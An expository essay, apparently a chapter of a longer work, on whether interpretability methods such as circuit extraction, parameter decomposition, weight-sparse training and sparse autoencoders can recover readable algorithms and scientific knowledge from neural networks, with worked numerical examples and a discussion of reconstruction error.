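A graph of one prediction can leave open how the model handles other inputs. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. The second path contains a feature that promotes answers ending in 5. It might respond to any pair of numbers whose sum ends in 5, or only to pairs that end in 6 and 9. Both readings fit the graph equally well, but only under the first would the feature also respond to 38 + 57. Ameisen and colleagues initially chose the broader reading for a feature like this, based on examples of text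 that activated it. They discovered that the narrower one was correct by looking at the feature's response to every sum of two numbers below 100.

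## Recovering an algorithm that holds across inputs

A network's activations change with every input, but its weights stay the same. To learn how a model adds any two numbers, not just 36 and 59, researchers therefore have to work out what the weights do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. For microscope AI, people must also be able to run the algorithm without the network.

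### Addition on a circle

In the best-known success, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which means adding two numbers a and b and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. For p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. They then worked out from the weights and activations how the network did it.

1. The network turns each number n into the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°.

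2. It adds the two angles, x and y, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. In the example this gives 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the angle for 2.

3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right remainder.

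For a = 3, b = 4 and c = 2, a + b − c is 5, so the score is cos(2πk) = 1 for every k. The other answers do worse:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The network uses several values of k, probably because adding their scores separates the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1 alone, the best wrong answer scores 0.31, and the margin almost disappears for larger p. When p is 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998.

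Anyone with a calculator can follow these steps, which replace a table of 12,769 sums for p = 113. The result is an example of a complete extraction, although it revealed no new arithmetic. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the network had a single task and the researchers could check every possible input.

### The clock and the pizza

A different network can give all the same answers but compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues call the procedure described above the "clock". They also found networks that use a second procedure, the "pizza", which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

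For 3 and 4, at 216° and 288°, the midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling this gives 504°, or 144° again, so the answer is still 2. The difference is that a midpoint lies inside the circle, and it gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart. This weakens the score, which becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all give 2. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The right answer still comes first because the pizza's extra factor multiplies the scores of all five answers equally. We can therefore tell which procedure the network uses from its confidence, but not from its answers alone.

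Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could make it learn a different algorithm, and that some networks ran several in parallel. A researcher who mistakenly extracted the clock algorithm from a network that uses the pizza algorithm would still have a correct way to add, and would only be wrong about which sums the network does worse on. The same mistake could matter more with a protein model, because two procedures that agree on every known protein may disagree on a new one, and the researcher would have no known answer to check them against.

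### Whether a circuit has only one explanation

Researchers usually hope that interventions will settle which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

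A network can compute XOR as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". To test whether some neurons hold an intermediate step, researchers run the network on one input, replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a second input, and compare the output with what the algorithm predicts. Suppose the first input is a = 0, b = 0 and the second is a = 0, b = 1. The output should change to 1 if the neurons hold "a or b", and stay at 0 if they hold "a and not b".

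More than one algorithm can pass this test. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places. They also found many circuits that reproduced the network's output without error, and several consistent ways to interpret the neurons in a single circuit.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has to account for very few cases. A function with millions of inputs would rule out more candidate explanations, though a larger network would also allow more. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. For microscope AI, that seems reasonable when people can test the extracted procedure directly, but otherwise they are relying on it being the one the network uses.

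*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in pre-trained language models from three families. It starts with a group of neurons that researchers would report as the cause of a behaviour after a successful demonstration, then tests every subset of the group. It reports that two ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with ones from another input, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. In a case like the Dallas prompt, one laboratory might therefore report a neuron as essential while another reports it as irrelevant.

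### Splitting the weights into parts

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so researchers need some way to divide its weights into pieces they can study separately. Suppose a layer doubles the first number in its input and triples the second:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]] = [[2, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

For the input (1, 0), only the first part affects the output, so deleting the second leaves it unchanged. Parameter decomposition is a way to search for such parts in weights where the division isn't visible. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need only a few of them.

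The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, stored each part as a full set of weights for the network, which takes too much memory for large models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, builds parts from simpler pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one. During training, it removes a random fraction of each piece that an input supposedly doesn't need and checks that the output stays the same. Researchers used it mostly on toy models, and on one layer of a small GPT-2.

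*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method also searches for the deletions that do the most damage, because other deletions can hide what the network uses. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, so a test that tried only that deletion would call both unnecessary. Deleting just one changes the output by 5, which shows that the network was using them.

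Without this stricter test, a decomposition could just contain a separate piece for every training example. Each piece would reproduce the right output on its own example, and one more piece would make the total match the original weights. The result would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. If researchers can instead delete any combination of unneeded pieces while keeping the output right, they can also merge explanations. The pieces that explain one sentence, together with those that explain another, should still give the right output on both. Researchers could in principle build up from single predictions to an account of the whole network this way.

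About 10,000 of the decomposition's pieces are in use, and the model needs 205 of them for an average token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces their method marked as important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Leaving in random amounts of the other pieces raised this to 27%. The decomposition also still fails the stricter test if the search for harmful deletions runs long enough. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the predictions moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. The researchers don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible deletion, but they don't know how robust it must be for explanations to merge correctly.

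Some individual pieces have clear roles. For the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting two pieces lowers this to 0.046, and the model shifts towards other closing symbols. A graph of only 14 pieces predicts the bracket, but it fails completely under worst-case deletions. A graph built to withstand such deletions for a similar prompt has 162 pieces, even though it predicts only one punctuation mark in a very small model.

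Editing a piece is another way to test whether people understand it. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active on the first character of text faces such as ":)", and changed what it writes so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports that performance improved when its author fine-tuned only the one piece whose label was exclusively about German.

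The larger limitation is that these pieces don't yet amount to an algorithm. As in earlier work on attribution graphs, the researchers can measure how strongly one piece influenced another, but they don't know the function that connects them. Nobody could use the graph alone to calculate the model's output in the way that one can use the clock to calculate 3 + 4. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". A model with a trillion parameters would be about 15,000 times larger than the one the researchers decomposed.

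### Training networks with few connections

Developers could avoid some of this work by training a network that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

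They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every node outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

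A circuit for closing lists is more informative because it led to a prediction. The model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. One part of the circuit detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model closes each list correctly. But after 40 tokens the nested list's average is 0.05, so we would expect the model to mistake it for a flat one.

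Gao and colleagues found that the model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They had read a rule from the network and used it to predict behaviour on inputs they had not tried, which is close to what microscope AI requires. Here they learned of a flaw in the network's method rather than anything new about Python.

Parts outside these circuits may also be readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares single weights in sparse models with those in ordinary models, including the language model Pythia-70m. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

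For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match frontier models. They closely studied three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple, and understanding each one took about a day of a researcher's time.

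A sparse model that is far weaker than frontier models may never learn what people are looking for. As a possible solution, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. If the two models computed the same things, people could read the sparse one instead. The results so far are preliminary, and the sparse model would still need enough capacity to copy whatever makes the ordinary one worth studying.

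### Turning small networks into code

Michaud and colleagues (2024) developed MIPS, a program that can do the whole conversion from network to Python code for very small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries forward a state, which is a short list of numbers.

Suppose such a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones (the example is not theirs). Its state might always be close to one of two points. Calling these 0 and 1 and recording what happens after each input gives a table:

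| Old state | Input | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is XOR, so the whole network reduces to "new state = old state XOR input". MIPS automates these steps, from simplifying the network to searching for a formula that fits the table. It found working programs for about half of a set of simple algorithmic tasks, without learning from human-written code.

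The output is a program that people can read, run and test on strings of any length, which is what microscope AI requires. But the method depends on reducing the state to a few bits or whole numbers. A state of 20 bits already has about a million possible values, and it isn't clear that a language model's activations can be reduced in this way.

### An algorithm from a model of blood cells

In most of these examples, people could have written the program themselves. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, claims to have extracted something biologists can use. scGPT is a transformer trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov reports that it represents how blood cells develop from stem cells as a branching surface with about eight to ten dimensions, and that he has turned this representation into a standalone algorithm.

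The algorithm has three stages. The first multiplies a cell's gene measurements by matrices copied from scGPT's attention heads. A small trained adaptor then reduces the result to ten numbers, and a simple readout uses these to classify the cell or estimate how far it has developed. An AI system did the initial search, testing dozens of hypotheses against fixed criteria, and Kendiukhov then investigated the successful one.

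He compared the algorithm with established methods on cells from a separate data set. Its strongest result was in ordering cells by development, where its average correlation with the known order was 0.439, against 0.331 for Palantir, the best established method. These figures ignore whether an ordering runs forwards or backwards. When direction counts, the algorithm's average falls to 0.249, though the established methods all score close to zero or below. The classification results were more mixed. The algorithm was best at separating some closely related cell types, but the unprocessed gene measurements were slightly better for identifying stages of development, and Palantir led on two other measures.

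The comparison on ordering may favor the extracted algorithm. Kendiukhov trained the adaptor on distances from an existing chart of blood development, such as the number of steps between two cell types, and then scored the orderings against developmental stages from the same kind of chart. Palantir and several of the other methods don't learn from such a chart, so some of the advantage could come from what biologists already knew rather than from scGPT. Training the same adaptor on the unprocessed measurements would help to separate the two, but the main benchmark doesn't include this test. On six of eight measures, the extracted algorithm beat a much larger classifier trained on scGPT's ordinary output, which is some evidence that scGPT's weights matter.

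The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and the author ran the tests on outside data himself. Two of the three outside data sets met his criteria, but the third, a small set of lung cells, did not. The main benchmark divides the data in 88 ways, but these divisions reuse only 15 test donors, so they provide less evidence than 88 independent tests would. A replication by another group with new donors would add more evidence than further divisions of the same donors.

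Even if the result holds up, it is only partly an extraction. Kendiukhov reduced the copied weights to 5.9 megabytes by using a single attention head, without a significant loss in classification. Biologists could run this version without scGPT, but it is a matrix of about 1.4 million numbers, and nobody can learn much by reading it. He also made a much smaller version with 16 factors, each linked to short lists of genes, which is readable but performs no better than the baselines. In an intermediate version, four factors account for 66% of the damage from deleting factors one at a time, and they correspond to recognisable groups of genes. But keeping only those four reduces accuracy at identifying a cell's branch of development from 0.82 to 0.57.

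### How far a network resembles a compiled program

Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program is still in use. Goodfire, which employs several of the researchers who worked on the 2026 decomposition, calls a model's weights "neural code".

The circuits for closing strings and lists resemble programs in that each has a few parts with definite roles. Programs also reuse the same devices, which makes them shorter, and networks seem to do this too. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gives the example of image networks that detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two, an arrangement that recurs in many models. Olah also found that a more capable image network, InceptionV1, had clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts might stay clear but become alien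 to people.

One important weakness of the comparison is that a trained network may not contain a short program to recover. A compiled program usually comes from readable source code, which programmers divided into functions so that they could understand it. Researchers can compile such programs into network weights for use as tests, but ordinary training starts from random weights and rewards only good predictions.

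Some knowledge certainly has no short form. A table like the one for addition with p = 113, but with random answers, takes about 87,000 bits to write out. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. A network that learned a random table would have to store it, and the best readable program for the network would be the table itself.

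Language models may store much of what they know as something between a general rule and a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow patterns that together usually give the right answer. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds only to numbers ending in 6 and 9 looks like one such pattern. Kendiukhov cites a similar finding in biology. Sparse autoencoders found over 107,000 interpretable features in scGPT and a related model, but only 6.2% of the proteins that switch genes on and off showed responses specific to the genes they control. These models appear to have learned many associations but little about cause and effect.

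Many weak patterns can together support a confident answer that has no short explanation. Suppose a model combines 1,000 independent clues about whether a protein will bind to a drug, and each clue moves the log-odds up or down by 0.1. If 520 clues favour binding and 480 count against it, the total is 40 × 0.1 = 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. But a typical selection of ten clues gives odds of only 1.04 to 1. A biologist could look up any clue but would still need a computer to add them all up and make the prediction.

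She also would not know whether a shorter explanation existed. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given body of data, so failing to find a shorter explanation is weak evidence that none exists. Astronomers used long tables of planetary positions for centuries before Kepler's laws replaced much of them with a few lines.

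## Measuring what a decomposition leaves unexplained

Researchers can measure what a decomposition leaves unexplained by comparing it with the original network, much as astronomers could compare Kepler's laws with the observed positions of the planets. If a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a reconstruction x̂, the reconstruction error is x − x̂. An auditor looking for one dangerous goal may be able to tolerate a large error, but people who want to make decisions without the model can't use anything left in the error, so they need to know how large it is and what it contains.

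### Three measures of the same dictionary

Variance explained compares the error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and each explained at least 65% of the variance.

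Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the model finish its computation, and record its loss, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. They then compare the damage with what happens if they remove the layer's activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

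Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 with the layer removed, and 2.2 with the autoencoder in its place. Removing the layer adds 10 to the loss, and the autoencoder recovers 9.8 of that, or 98%.

That score is high mainly because removing the layer raises the loss so much. If the researchers replaced the activation with its average instead of with zero, the loss might rise only to 6.0, and the same dictionary would score 3.8 out of 4, or 95%. Published studies use both baselines, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against comparing scores across them.

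A compute-equivalent measure avoids the choice of baseline. It gives the amount of training compute that would produce a model with a loss of 2.2. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, so suppose that it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is then

(2.2 / 2.0)^(1/0.05) = 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

By this measure, a dictionary that recovers 98% of the loss does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 6.7. If the exponent were −0.1, the factor would be 2.6, so researchers need a good estimate of how loss falls with compute for the model in question.

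*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports both kinds of score for GPT-4. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the activations of one layer near the end of the network. Its reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, compared with a baseline that set the activations to zero. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

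The closest recent counterpart to the GPT-4 figure is the 8–12% of training that Bushnaq and colleagues reported for their parameter decomposition in 2026. The percentages are similar, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole network, one far smaller than GPT-4, while the GPT-4 dictionary replaced the activations at a single layer. The percentages are also only roughly comparable because stopping a training run early isn't quite the same as planning a run with less compute.

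### Why the measures disagree

Variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. A dictionary that reproduces only the first number explains 99% of the variance but loses the information that determines the answer.

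*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Braun and colleagues studied one site in a language model and found that the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output beyond the first position in the text. An ordinary dictionary still used 593 features for that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. By contrast, the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has little variance but a large effect.

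Variance explained and recovered performance also diverge in new sets of dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Variance explained was high almost everywhere. But when they put the reconstructions into the model, they recovered much less of its performance at layers 2 to 4 than at earlier layers. Recovery improved again at deeper layers. Allowing 160 active features instead of 80 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions.

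### What the error contains

Researchers call the error of a sparse autoencoder its "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether this error has structure. They calculated the error for each activation from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted a linear function to predict the error from the activation.

In a toy case, suppose a dictionary has a feature for the first of two numbers but none for the second. It turns (3, 2) into (3, 0). The error, (0, 2), is the second number, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary does have a feature for the second number, but the feature doesn't respond to amounts below 1. An amount of 0.5 produces an error of 0.5, while an amount of 2 produces no error, and no linear formula fits both. Linear error therefore suggests that the dictionary is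 missing whole directions, while nonlinear error must have another cause.

Depending on the dictionary, the best formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variation explained. Large and small dictionaries also made their largest errors on the same tokens. The error is therefore far from random, though people could not necessarily interpret it just because it is predictable.

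As dictionaries grow, the linear part shrinks. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, as long as the number of active features didn't change. At some other layers it fell a little. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fit for the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 features, 22% for about a million, and 19% for a billion. A thousandfold increase beyond the million would thus gain only three percentage points. The last figure is a long extrapolation, and a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove that no method could explain the rest.

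One explanation is that some features are rare or weak, and a larger dictionary would find them. Engels and colleagues think these missing features are mostly in the linear part, since that is the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows.

Another possibility is that the activations contain something dense, which needs many directions at once and can't be captured by a sum of a few features. In the extreme case it would be noise. Gao and colleagues suggested this after finding a similar constant in their own fits. When they trained autoencoders on random data, larger dictionaries hardly helped. By the fitted exponents, doubling the dictionary cuts the reducible error by under 3% on random data, compared with about 16% on GPT-2's activations.

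The autoencoder may also add errors by choosing the wrong features or the wrong amounts of them. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but used a slower, more careful procedure to choose the features for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor choice of features doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the network explained more of that error, between 4% and 14%.

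They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but the differences are small. Both parts affected the model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

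### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph represents the transcoder's errors as error nodes. The graph shows what an error node influences but not what produced it, so anyone tracing the reasoning backwards has to stop there.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters with two scores. The completeness score looks at one step at a time, and gives the share of a node's input that comes from features or from the words of the prompt. The replacement score looks at whole paths from the prompt to the output and counts only the influence that meets no error node on the way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares the results for an 18-layer model, where both kinds of transcoder had 10 million features in total:

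| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

Even the better method attributes 39% of the influence to error nodes. The survey suggests that the replacement score improved so much more than completeness because the paths are shorter, and a rough calculation supports this. If 80% of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, 60% avoids them over 2.3 steps (0.8^2.3). At 78% per step, 40% avoids them over 3.7 steps. Both estimates are close to the measured scores.

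Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model takes, so some of the higher score may come from a less faithful account of the reasoning. By the same calculation, a ten-step argument that keeps 80% of the influence free of error nodes at each step would keep only 11% overall.

These percentages don't convert into percentages of variance. Nor do they give the share of the model's knowledge that people could read.

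### How rare a concept can be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They searched by giving the model each borough's name and examining the five most active features, so they may have missed some. But they also found that the missing concepts followed a pattern.

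"Scaling Monosemanticity" found that a concept was more likely to have its own feature if its name appeared more often in text like that used for training. The paper tested between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories, such as chemical elements and foods. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when it appeared slightly less than once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live features (those that activate at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens.

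By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. For activations of 4,096 numbers, such a dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights.

The training data would also contain few examples of a very rare concept. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in that data, while one that appears once in a million would appear about 40,000 times. Many researchers train a dictionary on only 500 million tokens, in which the rarer concept would appear 0.5 times on average.

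Learning a rare concept also does little to reduce the dictionary's training loss. Suppose that giving the concept its own feature reduces the squared error by 1 each time the concept appears. If it appears once in a billion tokens, the average reduction is a billionth per token. Slightly refining a common feature, so that the error falls by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, reduces the average error by 10,000 times as much.

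Counting a feature as live only if it activates in a sample of text can miss features for rare concepts. A perfect feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have only about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so researchers would almost always count it as dead. Some training methods, including that of Gao and colleagues, push dead features to reconstruct other parts of the error, which could overwrite a rare concept the dictionary had already learned.

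A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data whose true features are known, with a few very common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true features and the other three types found only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

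The dictionary can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. People could recover the concept by reading the two features together, but only if they knew which features to combine, and they probably wouldn't know that for a concept they had never heard of.

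### Specialised dictionaries

A biologist doesn't need a dictionary of everything a model knows, so she could train one only on text about her own subject, where the concepts she cares about are more common. If one token in a thousand of general text is clinical, a concept that appears only in clinical text, and once in a billion tokens overall, appears once in a million clinical tokens. A sample of 500 million clinical tokens would then contain 500 examples of it, compared with an average of half an example in the same amount of general text. By Templeton's rule, a million live features would be enough.

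*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tried this with clinical text and Gemma-2-9B. Its dictionaries left a smaller error on such text than Gemma Scope, a general set of dictionaries for the same model. Less of the error was linear, which suggests that the specialised dictionaries had learned directions that the general ones missed. Specialisation therefore appears to help with missing features but not with the nonlinear error.

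It is also unclear how far the benefit extends. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude's training text, so they couldn't tell whether a concept was missing because it was rare in the dictionaries' text or because it was rare in Claude's. Training a dictionary on specialised text can solve only the first problem. Someone also has to choose the subject beforehand, so a connection between, say, immunology and materials science might be rare in both fields' text and appear in neither dictionary.

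### Noise or specialist knowledge

The remainder might not matter to a microscope. Some of it may be noise, as Gao and colleagues suggested, and some may duplicate what other features represent, as in the New York example. Directions with a lot of variance can have almost no effect on the output, so a large unexplained share of the variance could contain very little knowledge. If all this is right, people could read the dictionary and safely ignore the remainder.

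Microscope AI is meant to teach us things that few people know. Such things are probably rare in text, and dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. The reconstruction error also affects a model more like a partial switch to a different input than like random noise. Engels and colleagues cite experiments by Gurnee in which reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In later experiments, this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews work by Marks and colleagues in which removing certain error nodes severely disrupted a circuit.

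Average scores can't settle the question, because specialist text has so little weight in them. The constructed model described earlier has a loss of 2.0. Suppose that one token in a thousand belongs to specialist text. If a dictionary leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged but doubles it to 4.0 on specialist text, the average rises only to 2.002. The dictionary recovers 99.98% of the loss and the compute-equivalent measure drops by about 2%, even though the dictionary may have lost everything that a specialist wanted to learn.

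The compute-equivalent figure for GPT-4 doesn't show that the dictionary lost whatever GPT-4 learned in the last 90% of its training, because two models with the same average loss can fail on different things. The dictionary might make every prediction slightly worse instead of removing the most advanced knowledge.

A more useful test would measure how much of the model's advantage over existing human knowledge the reconstruction preserves. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the best existing rule correctly predicts whether a protein is stable in 70 cases out of 100, and a protein model does so in 90. With the reconstruction in place, the model gets 78 right. It keeps 87% of its accuracy but only 40% of its advantage over the rule (8 out of 20). The share of the advantage matters more for microscope AI, and researchers can calculate it from laboratory results without understanding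 how the model makes its predictions.

If the advantage survives without the error, the dictionary must contain enough of the relevant information, and the error held only noise or duplicate information. If the advantage disappears, the error may have held knowledge the dictionary lacks, or removing it may have produced an unusual activation that disrupted the model. Researchers could test this by adding the error from one protein to the reconstruction for another. If the prediction moves towards the right answer for the first protein, the error carries information about that protein. If errors from any protein restore accuracy equally well, the model probably just needed an activation of a normal size and shape.

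Researchers could repeat this with the linear and nonlinear parts separately, because the remedy depends on which part contains the specialist knowledge. Finding it in the linear part would be a reason to train larger or more specialised dictionaries. I suspect much of it is there, because which features are missing depends so closely on frequency. If it were in the nonlinear part, larger dictionaries of the present kind would probably never find it, and researchers would need a different way to decompose the activations.

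## Telling facts about the world from artifacts of the model

Researchers could explain every computation in a network and still draw a false conclusion about the world from it. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and researchers find a feature that makes a positive diagnosis more likely. The feature responds to a small metal marker in the corner of the image. Technicians use this marker on the portable scanner, which they take to patients too ill to leave their beds. The marker predicts pneumonia well in this hospital, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

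Someone who reports this feature could be making any of four claims, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test | Result for the metal marker |
|---|---|---|
| Training put the pattern in the activations | Look for it in an untrained network | The untrained network has no such feature |
| The network uses the pattern | Change it and observe the output | The diagnosis changes |
| The pattern reflects the training data, not a quirk of one network | Repeat the analysis with other networks and data sets | Other networks trained on similar images learn it too |
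| The pattern is true of the world | Run a new experiment or use independent data | It fails at a hospital that puts the marker on every image |

Microscope AI needs a claim about the world, which the highest grade of elicitation also adds. The other tests are cheaper than a laboratory experiment and can remove many false leads before anyone runs one. Failing one of these tests doesn't prove a pattern false, since a network could contain a true pattern it never uses.

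Interventions can show how a model handles a claim without showing whether the claim is true. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that studied questions such as where James thinks the World Cup final is, after a text says he wrongly believes it is in Los Angeles. When the system switched off one attention head in the small language model Pythia-1B, accuracy on such questions fell from 86% to 34%. Accuracy on where the final really is, after the same misleading text, was still 71%. Another part of the system repeats successful experiments with different methods, data sets or models. This can confirm how models represent beliefs, but finding out where the final is requires evidence from outside the model.

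### What an untrained network contains

If a method finds as much in an untrained network as in a trained one, its results aren't evidence of what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions of each, for example by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomized models.

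A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to try to identify the words on which that feature was active. In many settings the labels for random networks did about as well as those for trained ones, and the reconstructions were similarly accurate. In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every word, and the labels did little better than chance.

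The noise control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the word "dog" into much the same activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" and a labeller can describe it correctly. The feature reflects a pattern that was already in the text and that the network only preserved.

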